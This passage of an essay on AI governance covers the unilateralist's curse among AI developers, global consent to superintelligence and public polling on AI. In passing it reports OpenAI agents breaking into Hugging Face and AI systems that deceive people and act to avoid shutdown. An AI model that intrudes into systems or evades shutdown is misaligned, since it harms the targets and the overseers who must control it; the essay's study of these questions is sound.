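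Suppose three scientists each plan to publish if they think publication would be good, and one of them does think so. Her decision matters only if the other two stay silent, which would mean that both think it would be bad. Given their silence, she should put the chance that publication is good at only 25%, so she should stay silent too. But if all three reason like this, she can no longer infer what the others think from their silence, and she is back to relying on her own impression. They can avoid this circularity by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time.

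With 15 scientists and equal stakes, each one who has a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, someone then publishes a harmful discovery about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they naively follow their impressions. Scientists who use the 15% rule also suppress a good discovery about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

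This shows that adding more actors need not make a mistake inevitable. It doesn't refute Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss rational discounting themselves, and the post says their result is correct. The post also cites a study of federal auctions in which bidding firms avoided the winner's curse impressively well. But firms that bid repeatedly find out what they won and can learn from overpaying. An AI developer may face a particular kind of release decision only once, so it probably has fewer chances to learn to avoid the curse.

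### Correlated errors

The calculation treats the five actors as independent judges, but AI developers clearly aren't independent. They read the same research, hire from the same small pool of people and use many of the same tests. If a shared test fails to detect a danger, all of them may miss it.

If half of the variance in each company's error comes from a source that all five share, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the −1 act falls from 58% to about 41%. This weakens the curse, but it also makes voting less useful, because the chance that a majority approves the act rises from 3% to about 11%. If the companies' errors were identical, five companies would do no better or worse than one, and every rule in the table would fail 16% of the time.

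A shared bias is more serious. If all five overestimated the value of every act by 1, the act worth −1 would look neutral on average. At least one of them would go ahead 97% of the time, and a majority would approve it half of the time. Bostrom and colleagues correctly say that such bias is a separate problem from the unilateralist's curse, but it still limits what their remedies can do. Optimistic developers who consult only one another will mostly hear their own optimism repeated, so they would also need to consult people who are less optimistic.

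Disagreement about AI may not be much like random error. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks experts' arguments into their premises. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the fears are overstated, assumes that many groups will build AI at once and that good systems can defend against rogue ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a more pessimistic computer scientist, expects systems to keep improving until they can modify themselves. Averaging their views would not cancel out noise, because if LeCun's premises are right, Yampolskiy's warnings will be wrong about every release, and vice versa. The most optimistic developer still decides, but it is likely to be the same developer each time, for the same reason, and experience might not correct its judgment.

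### Mixed motives

AI companies are not pure altruists, and they face financial pressure to move quickly. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), points out that a developer recoups much of the enormous cost of training a leading model in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive.

In the model, private gain works like a lower threshold for acting. If each of five companies would profit enough to accept any act it values above −0.5, the chance that one of them goes ahead with the −1 act rises from 58% to 84%. The curse is still present, but some of the added risk comes from companies that knowingly accept a small harm to others. A tax or a fine might change their minds, but sharing evidence will not. Competitive racing is a separate cause of haste. A company may release a system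 it considers unsafe because it expects a rival to do so anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who see a case for slowing down but can't risk doing it alone.

This makes the model more useful for estimating the minimum size of the problem than for forecasting it. Bostrom and colleagues show that the problem would remain even if the right people ran the AI companies, as long as those people judged independently and each could act alone.

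### Beneficial dissenters

A more awkward objection comes from historical cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking was wrong. If he had imagined a vote among these colleagues and followed it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the principle also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing for their argument.

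Hornbein (2020) takes the objection further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He adds examples of dissenters such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and argues that society already discourages independent action through punishment, loyalty and the urge to conform. He thinks another general reason to defer would slow progress almost everywhere. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons, he prefers arguments about the specific harm.

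Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the dissenters who were right and forget those who were wrong. Ellsberg might also have imagined a wider vote that included the American public, which might well have favoured the leak. They leave open who should have a vote. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. If that deference is still strong, removing the curse alone could make things worse. They suspect that it has weakened in science, where originality now wins prizes.

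The 2013 version adds an argument from luck. Centuries of successful innovation may have been closer to one large bet on science than to thousands of separate bets, and that one bet could have been unwise and still have succeeded. This is a clever reply, but it would be more convincing with some independent reason to think the bet unwise. The same version also raises the concern that conformity might help groups that are already powerful. A criminal cartel, for instance, is less dangerous if its bosses find it hard to cooperate. AI companies that agreed to defer to one another would become safer in one respect, but they would also find it easier to agree on things that benefit only themselves.

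Commenters on Hornbein's essay raise two points that seem right to me-too simple historical comparisons.

 

One commenter notes that the famous dissenters and their opponents often had different goals. The Church and Galileo had different values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had their own conduct to hide. Such cases fall outside the model, so they are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. Another commenter suggests that acting alone may be good until a technology arrives that makes a single mistake irreversible. A third answers that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions. That is a fair warning against exaggeration, but people could have recovered from a printing press that turned out badly.

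### What the model shows about AI companies

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse and asks where it matters in practice. Institutions already deal with much of the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people expect to fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, in areas with weak regulation, and for new technologies. He names future AI, not the AI of 2016, as a case of all three.

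AI is now somewhat more regulated. Just Security points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and reduce systemic risks. But OpenAI itself still made the final decision about GPT-6 Astra, whereas a drug company must get through trials before it can sell anything. So Armstrong's advice that large technology companies should not rely on their own first judgment still applies.

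Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows both the value and the limits of restraint by one company. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. Instead, Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models.

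In the model, if one of five actors decides never to go ahead, the chance that somebody does falls only from 58% to 50%. This understates what Anthropic achieved, because the model leaves out timing. A leading developer that holds back can give everyone else months to prepare, which may be worth more than the eight-point drop. But others get that time only if the leader is cautious, and Just Security finds it alarming that governments had to rely on a company's goodwill.

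The evidence does not support treating OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra five months later as an example of the curse. Astra was a different model with its own safeguards, and the defenders had had time to prepare. Also, when one company releases what another held back, the first may have been too optimistic or the second too cautious. Telling which is true requires knowing what each company believed, on what evidence, and how the release turned out. Companies publish some of their reasoning, but outsiders seldom see the estimates of the people who argued against a release.

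The model is more useful for showing how the number of actors affects the risk. With the same errors as before, three companies would produce a mistaken release 40% of the time and ten would do so 82% of the time, even if the added companies were just as careful. Anything that spreads a dangerous capability to more actors therefore adds to the risk, including open-weight releases, theft and unauthorised access. Just Security mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, so Anthropic may not have been the only one deciding how Mythos was used, even while it was holding it back.

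## Could humanity consent to transformative AI?

Voting would help well-meaning developers avoid mistakes, but it would not give them anyone else's permission. Even if five companies judged every risk correctly, they would still be imposing those risks on eight billion people. The most developed idea of permission for a risk is medicine's informed consent, and much of the argument about consenting to AI is about whether informed consent can work for a whole population.

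### Informed consent in medicine

For much of medical history, doctors decided what was best and patients trusted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, over the twentieth century, this gave way to an ethic that tries to put patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, an important influence in research, made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". American judges set it out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners.

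In medicine, a patient's consent is valid only if she is competent to decide, has been told about the risks and alternatives, understands them, and is free from coercion and manipulation. She may refuse treatment even if all her doctors think she is wrong and refusing might kill her.

These conditions are harder to meet outside a hospital. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that patients and doctors usually agree on the aim of restoring health, so they only have to discuss whether a treatment is worth its risks. With a new technology, people often dispute the aim as well. Some opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, said the existing network was good enough and the new masts served only "addicted consumers". The risks of technologies are also less certain, because most spread under uncontrolled conditions, whereas medicines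 go through controlled trials. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to treatment, but that each individual should have less power to decide the outcome.

### Hansson's dilemma

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent does not work for groups. If everyone affected by a large project has the right to refuse, a single person can stop it. Otherwise, the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", in the words Häggström quotes, and Hansson thinks it should not be called informed consent.

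Giving every person the right to refuse would amount to a ban on the project, however good it was. Even if each of eight billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03%.

Giving a veto only to people whose vital interests are at stake may work for motorways. A family whose house is in a motorway's path could block it, but a driver who dislikes the route could not. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, though, everyone has a vital interest at stake, so this rule would still give everyone a veto.

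Hansson also objected that planners often cannot say exactly who belongs to the affected group, and that consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should help work out the alternatives. The second objection is especially relevant to AI companies, which usually present the public with a system they have already built. People might prefer a narrower system for medical research, for example, but they cannot ask for one if they can only accept or reject a general system. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues on democratic grounds that citizens should deliberate on which data AI systems use and what objectives they pursue. Developers make those choices long before release.

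### Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent

Solar geoengineering is probably the closest comparison in the literature, since it too would affect nearly everyone. The Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for geoengineering research, ask researchers to notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" to get their prior informed consent. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, argues that people who appeal to consent in this debate usually mean explicit consent and overlook two other kinds.

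Explicit consent means that each person actually agrees. Wong thinks this is the most direct way to make a decision legitimate, but it is practically impossible for geoengineering. Researchers cannot reach everyone, ask people who do not exist yet, or properly inform anyone about effects they do not understand themselves. It is also unclear how agreement could be voluntary when nobody can opt out of changes to the climate.

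Implied consent is inferred from what people do in similar situations. People who accept a certain risk of death from cars, for example, are taken to accept the same risk from another source. But this requires a common measure of risk, and nobody has reliable probabilities for geoengineering or superintelligence. People may also refuse a danger imposed by a distant company even if they accept the same danger to drive to work. Wong's most serious worry is that experts would infer consent on everyone's behalf, and could end up deciding for them while claiming to have their agreement.

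Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give under suitable conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and bargained on fair terms. It is easy to obtain because nobody has to be asked, but that also makes it suspect. People disagree about what makes a good life and a good society, so they may not accept the conditions a philosopher has chosen on their behalf.

Wong does not choose between explicit and hypothetical consent, arguing that the choice depends on what kind of democracy a person believes in. Someone who wants citizens to take part directly in decisions will probably insist on explicit consent, while someone content with elected representatives may find hypothetical consent to the institutions enough. He mentions three geoengineering researchers, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who recommended informed consent in 2009. By 2013 they had rejected it in favor of decisions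 by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

Häggström comes to a similar conclusion about AI. He accepts that the medical idea is a poor fit, but denies that this leaves companies free to proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent". Apart from the risk of extinction, he expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent is unjust. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and says that neither condition is met at present.

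This chooses one side of Hansson's dilemma rather than solving it. People who lose the vote will face the risk without having agreed to it. They get a fair procedure, which is also what justifies taxing people who voted against the tax. That justification is respectable, and modern states could hardly function without it. But it normally applies to people who had a vote, and most of the people an American AI company could harm do not vote in American elections.

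### Who should have a vote?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For Fung and Gray, this means being able to influence the decision, which might require only a serious hearing. In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a much stronger version, which would give the vote to "all interests possibly affected by any possible decision under any possible agenda" (quoted in Angell 2019, *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*).

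The word "possibly" allows the electorate to be settled before the vote. Under a rule that counted only actual effects, who should vote would depend on the result, which itself depends on who votes. For example, if a referendum rejected the release of an AI system, people abroad would never feel the effects of its release, so the rule would imply that they should not have voted.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts the implication that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. He argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. That seems optimistic, since people often have strong opinions about matters that don't affect them. Goodin also grants that a worldwide franchise may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathy for strangers is so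 limited.

The main rival to Goodin's principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone whom a law can coerce. *Who Should Decide?* lists a third answer, that the voters should be people who share a nationality or culture. Angell objects that Goodin's principle and the all-subjected principle would both give votes to tourists and four-year-olds. He proposes that people should get a vote on a decision only if it will actually affect their central, freely chosen life plans, or prevent them from forming or revising such plans.

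These principles produce very different electorates for ordinary laws. For superintelligence, Goodin's and Angell's would both include almost every adult alive, but the all-subjected principle would not. American law does not bind a farmer in Kenya, so under that principle he would have no claim to a say in whether the United States lets a company release a system, even if the system could kill him. This is a strong reason to think that subjection to law is too narrow a test here. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

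Perhaps each vote should be weighted by how much the decision affects the voter, a rule Angell and Huseby consider in *The All Affected Principle*. Everyone has a similar stake in avoiding extinction, but Bostrom found that the old and the sick might gain most from an early launch. To assign the weights, the organisers would first have to agree on how likely each outcome was, which is much of what the voters would be arguing about.

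A world vote sounds fanciful, but more modest steps may be possible without one. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that individual countries also extended the vote late in their democratisation. According to a blogger's 2021 notes on Goodin's 2007 article, his fallback is to compensate outsiders under international law. Compensation might help people who lose their jobs to foreign AI, but it would be no use after human extinction.

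### Ways to ask a population

Nobody can organise a world vote today, so the practical question is how well existing procedures could substitute for one. They need to inform people, represent those affected, protect those who lose out, and take some account of future generations.

An election fought on AI would at least give the winner real power to act. But voters choose a party for many reasons, so a government that won because of its tax policy could not easily claim permission to build superintelligence. And even if every American voted for a party that wanted to build it, about 96% of the world's population would have had no vote.

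Governments can ask for consent directly through a referendum. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no and the plant never opened, so voters can stop an expensive technology even after it is built. But the margin was about 30,000 votes, and a similar margin the other way would have exposed nearly half the voters to a risk they had just refused. Goodin supports supermajorities for big decisions and for protecting entrenched minorities, and both reasons seem to apply to transformative AI. With a supermajority requirement, fewer people would be exposed to risk against their will, but a beneficial system would be easier to block.

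Referendum voters have little reason to study a technical question closely, since one vote rarely changes the result. A citizens' assembly addresses this problem by giving a small group, chosen by lottery, time with experts before it makes a recommendation. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. Using both would probably work better for AI than using either alone, because the assembly can study the question carefully and the referendum gives the decision public authority.

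A global assembly has trouble representing everyone. In 2021, organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lottery. In a purely random draw of that size, a nation of five million would have about a 6% chance of getting even one member. Whoever selects the experts and writes the question also has a lot of influence. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for how a language model should behave. That was a real attempt at public input, but Anthropic did not ask them whether to build more powerful models.

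States can also consent for their populations by ratifying a treaty. This is the only one of these procedures that already works across borders, and government experts can study the details. But a majority of United Nations members could represent only about 5% of the world's people. Counting by population instead would give India and China together more than a third of the votes. Some governments would be consenting for people who have never had a chance to vote them out. A superintelligence would also affect states that refused to ratify the treaty.

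Minorities within a state may not accept its consent as theirs. Wong cites the philosopher Kyle Whyte's argument that Indigenous peoples should take part in geoengineering decisions early, through their own customary laws and ways of deciding. A national parliament's ratification of a treaty does not give them this kind of participation.

Hypothetical consent avoids these practical problems. One could use Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy to argue that a rational person would accept a large risk of death for the chance of a much longer life. But Aaronson would accept only a small risk of extinction, and Häggström doubts that most people would accept even that. If informed people disagree this much about acceptable risk, no hypothetical person could answer for all of them. Hypothetical consent may still help rule out proposals that nobody could reasonably accept, such as one that puts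 everyone at risk to enrich a few shareholders.

### People who do not exist yet

Future people can neither agree to nor refuse anything that people do now, including a ban on AI, so their lack of consent is not by itself an objection to AI. Present voters can at most take future people's interests seriously.

Goodin considers appointing guardians to vote on behalf of future people, as parents in effect do for children. This works less well for more distant generations. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now (Goodin gives the number as 256, which is the eighth). Each of those descendants will have just as many ancestors in the present generation, so nobody can be expected to feel much special responsibility for any one of them. Goodin prefers legal duties toward the future,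 perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when a government breaks them.

He also argues that one generation of voters has no right to bind the next, and compares this with John Stuart Mill's view that nobody may sell himself into slavery. Goodin was not writing about AI, but his argument implies that even a unanimous world vote could not authorise a system that later generations would be unable to overrule or switch off. Nor could the present generation impose a ban on AI that later generations had no way to repeal.

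### Gene editing and "broad societal consensus"

Scientists have already tried to make public agreement a condition for using a technology. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing said it would be irresponsible to proceed with clinical uses that pass changes on to later generations until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers did not say how to measure this consensus or who would announce that society had reached it.

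Some experts soon relaxed the second condition. In early 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. It asked for continuing public participation but not prior consensus.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and there was nothing like a consensus in favour of editing embryos in this way. The parents had signed consent forms that described the work as an AIDS vaccine project, so even their individual consent was doubtful. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

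A few months after the announcement, a group of prominent scientists and ethicists called for a fixed-length moratorium on this kind of editing. They proposed that afterwards each country could decide for itself whether to allow a particular use, provided that it gave notice, consulted other countries and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Letting each country judge whether a consensus exists suits gene editing reasonably well, because the most direct effects fall on one family and its descendants. The same approach would be a bad fit for superintelligence, since a system that one country agreed to build could endanger all the others.

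The 2015 declaration did not stop He Jiankui, but it probably helped make his experiment a disgrace rather than a triumph. That matters in a field where people depend on journals, grants and the respect of colleagues. AI companies depend more on customers and investors, who may care less whether society has agreed.

### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a similar demand. The statement, given in full in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

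The signatories were unusually varied. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computer science's highest prize for work that underlies modern AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed, and so did Steve Bannon, a prominent supporter of Donald Trump. Other signatories included Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. More than 30,000 people had added their names within days. The list is good evidence that the worry crosses party lines, but the signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

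Critics most often objected that the statement leaves its main terms undefined. Dean Ball, the policy writer, argued that any concrete version would be much less pleasant to sign. He thought enforcing the prohibition would require a global organisation with enormous power, and he did not see how safety research could continue if nobody could build the prohibited systems. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

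Tegmark is right that a demand can be reasonable before anyone has worked out the details, but in this case the details determine whether the prohibition would be temporary. A scientific consensus might mean 60% of AI researchers or 95%, and reaching the higher figure could take decades longer. The statement also does not specify whose buy-in counts. Requiring only a majority of Americans would ignore most of the people at risk, while requiring every country to agree would let a single government keep the prohibition in place forever. The statement does not require public buy-in before the prohibition begins, although a worldwide ban would also affect everyone.

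Some later campaigns have kept the two conditions without clarifying them. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats them almost word for word, but requires consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, where the 2025 statement used "will". That is a weaker test, because companies may be careless even if safe development is possible. Others have dropped the conditions. In autumn 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence".

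### Objections to requiring consent

The hundreds of millions of people who use AI products have arguably given implied consent to the ordinary risks of a chatbot, such as bad advice, which they can weigh for themselves. But using a chatbot to write letters is weak evidence that a person would accept a risk of extinction from a much more powerful successor. Many people also use AI because an employer requires it. Downes's *When One Affects Many* summarises Anouk Ruhaak's argument that one person's consent often affects many others, and that consent means nothing if people cannot opt out. Cancelling a subscription does not protect a person from what a superintelligence might do.

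In 2016, Sam Altman spoke of letting "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. The article says this never happened and that OpenAI's board consists mostly of current and former executives. It also claims that the public would probably vote to end the whole project, but its evidence is that many people dislike AI at work and in daily life, which doesn't show how they would vote on superintelligence.

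A better objection is that nobody asked the world's permission for electricity, the printing press or the internet. If their inventors had needed it, much of the wealth these technologies created might never have existed. Häggström accepts this as an argument against individual vetoes. It is a weaker argument against collective consent, because societies have often demanded permission once they understood a danger, as they did with medicines and nuclear reactors. Early users of electricity could also risk their own lives without endangering the rest of the world. Still, consent can't be required for every invention with global effects, and requiring it for every new chatbot would be hard to defend. Anyone who wants to require it for AI therefore has to say how large and how permanent a risk must be before consent is needed.

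The hardest objection is that refusing AI also imposes risks on people who did not agree to them. Someone dying of a disease that AI might have cured has not consented to a pause. Angell counts omissions as decisions when he asks who should have a vote, and on that view a pause needs the consent of those affected as much as a launch does.

Medical consent is only a partial guide to consent for AI. A doctor may not operate without consent, even if the patient will die without the operation, so the default is to do nothing. But a patient's refusal binds only herself, while a population's decision to accept or refuse AI also binds those who disagree, whether they are sick people who would gladly have taken the risk or people who did not want to be exposed to it.

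A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that a pause is usually easier to reverse than a launch. People outvoted on a refusal can campaign to change it, and it would be fairer to make the refusal expire unless voters renew it. If voters approve the launch of a system that might escape human control, people may never get to vote on the subject again.

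## What do people say when they are asked?

Pollsters have asked people about superintelligence, mostly in the United States, but nobody has held a public vote on it. Most Americans say companies should not build superintelligence under present conditions. Many also want their country to stay ahead of China and hope that AI will cure diseases. Surveys in other countries are rarer and mostly concern the regulation of ordinary AI.

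### The survey released with the Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a detailed American survey and released it alongside the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence. The description included both supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

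When asked how such AI should be developed, 30% said it never should be, and 34% said only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives this breakdown and discloses that the institute funds its publisher. The two groups add up to the 64% that campaigners usually quote. Another 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the rest were ambivalent or unsure.

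Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". On that basis, Max Tegmark said in a Future of Life Institute press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95% includes people who were content with normal commercial development or had no firm view. It would be fairer to say that about two-thirds opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions and about one in six accepted it.

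The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 57% did not want anyone to build even "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, either ever (17%) or until someone had proved it safe and controllable (40%).

Other answers are harder to interpret. When respondents rated several policies separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. The two policies are compatible if the pause comes first and regulation follows, but respondents could also approve of both because they didn't have to choose between them. Respondents also rated reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. Some of them probably misread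 the question, since it is hard to believe that so many Americans are unconcerned about extinction.

The survey also covered who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and the companies building the technology fourth. But respondents who scored lowest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do put the companies first.

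Of the people who scored well on that test, 72% opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of the low scorers. People may become more worried as they learn more, but the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who follows news about AI risk had an advantage. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually relaxed, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. We can't tell from these figures what the whole public would think if it were better informed.

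### Safety rules or a ban

People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters and had them choose between pairs of policies. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, including no regulation and a ban.

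Three years earlier, the same think tank had found that 63% of voters said regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Opinion may have changed since then, and a ban on advanced AI is broader than a ban on superintelligence. But the simplest explanation is that many people who endorse preventing something dangerous still prefer strict rules to a ban when offered both. Some of the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey might therefore settle for much less than the prohibition in its statement.

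### After the incidents of summer 2026

By September 2026, Americans had heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and that the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. About a third were unsure or did not answer, a large share for a question so prominent in the news.

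There is little sign that the incidents caused this caution. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. But *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that 63% already said "too quickly" in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The polls worded the question differently, and Pew let people say they were unsure, which 16% did, so these comparisons could hide a small change but probably not a large one.

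The bigger shift came in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched, to 52% the following summer. It was 52% again in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

The parties may be moving apart, though, and their agreement may not last. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the later Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. By then, Donald Trump had come out against slowing down, and some of his supporters may have followed him. But the two polls used different methods, so comparing them can't establish that the parties are diverging.

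Americans' views on competing with China over AI seem contradictory. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of other countries. But in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development completely.

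Both results can be right, because a person may care more about safety than about winning and still want to win. A respondent who says slowing down would be good has not agreed to slow down while China carries on, which is the choice a government would face without an international agreement.

### How much risk for how much benefit?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that came closer to the trade-offs Bostrom and Häggström argue about. About half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

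These answers are far more cautious than Bostrom's calculation, in which 20 extra years of life justified up to a 33% risk of death. By his formula, a risk that starts at 5% and falls tenfold over ten years justifies no delay, at least for people who do not discount the future. The catastrophes Noetel mentions include biological and nuclear attacks, which might kill far fewer than everyone, so the respondents were arguably turning down a gamble even more favorable than Bostrom's.

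That doesn't make them irrational, since they may have cared about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out, or doubted that anyone would deliver the 20 extra years. Supporting a delay is also easy in a questionnaire, and someone with a fatal illness might answer differently. The result is still evidence against claims that any sensible person would accept such a gamble. But about half the respondents would apparently accept a 1% risk, so a majority vote on that offer could have gone either way.

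Noetel leads with the finding that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That finding is less useful, because almost anyone would ask for that level of safety if nobody mentioned the trade-offs.

### Other countries and international rules

The strongest multi-country evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents said how far they agreed or disagreed "that AI requires regulation", and support was strong in all seven countries.

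Lundgren and Tallberg then showed people pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and asked which they preferred. Each regulation aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. By varying these features, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

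Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety rather than innovation (roughly 56% versus 44%). Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. On average, they rated even the less popular options favourably.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty, because American and Chinese cooperation would matter most. But the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI, so it might also be stronger for superintelligence, which Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about.

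Pollsters have asked few direct questions about an AI treaty or a ban on superintelligence. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online tally of surveys, puts support for an international treaty on AI at 59.5% and for a ban on superintelligence at 62.8%. Each figure comes from a few questions asked in a single country.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, finds that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons. We therefore should not assume that the rest of the world shares American worries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025.

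Pollsters pay the least attention to poorer countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and Vietnam. That is much better coverage than most polls have, but neither this poll nor Lundgren and Tallberg's includes a very poor country such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people.

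### Do people care enough to vote on it?

People who worry about AI will not necessarily vote on the issue. In the Public First poll, just over a third of people ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of migration and energy security. But their worries may be about jobs, energy bills or children's homework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendlier to the industry, found that American voters worried more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control.

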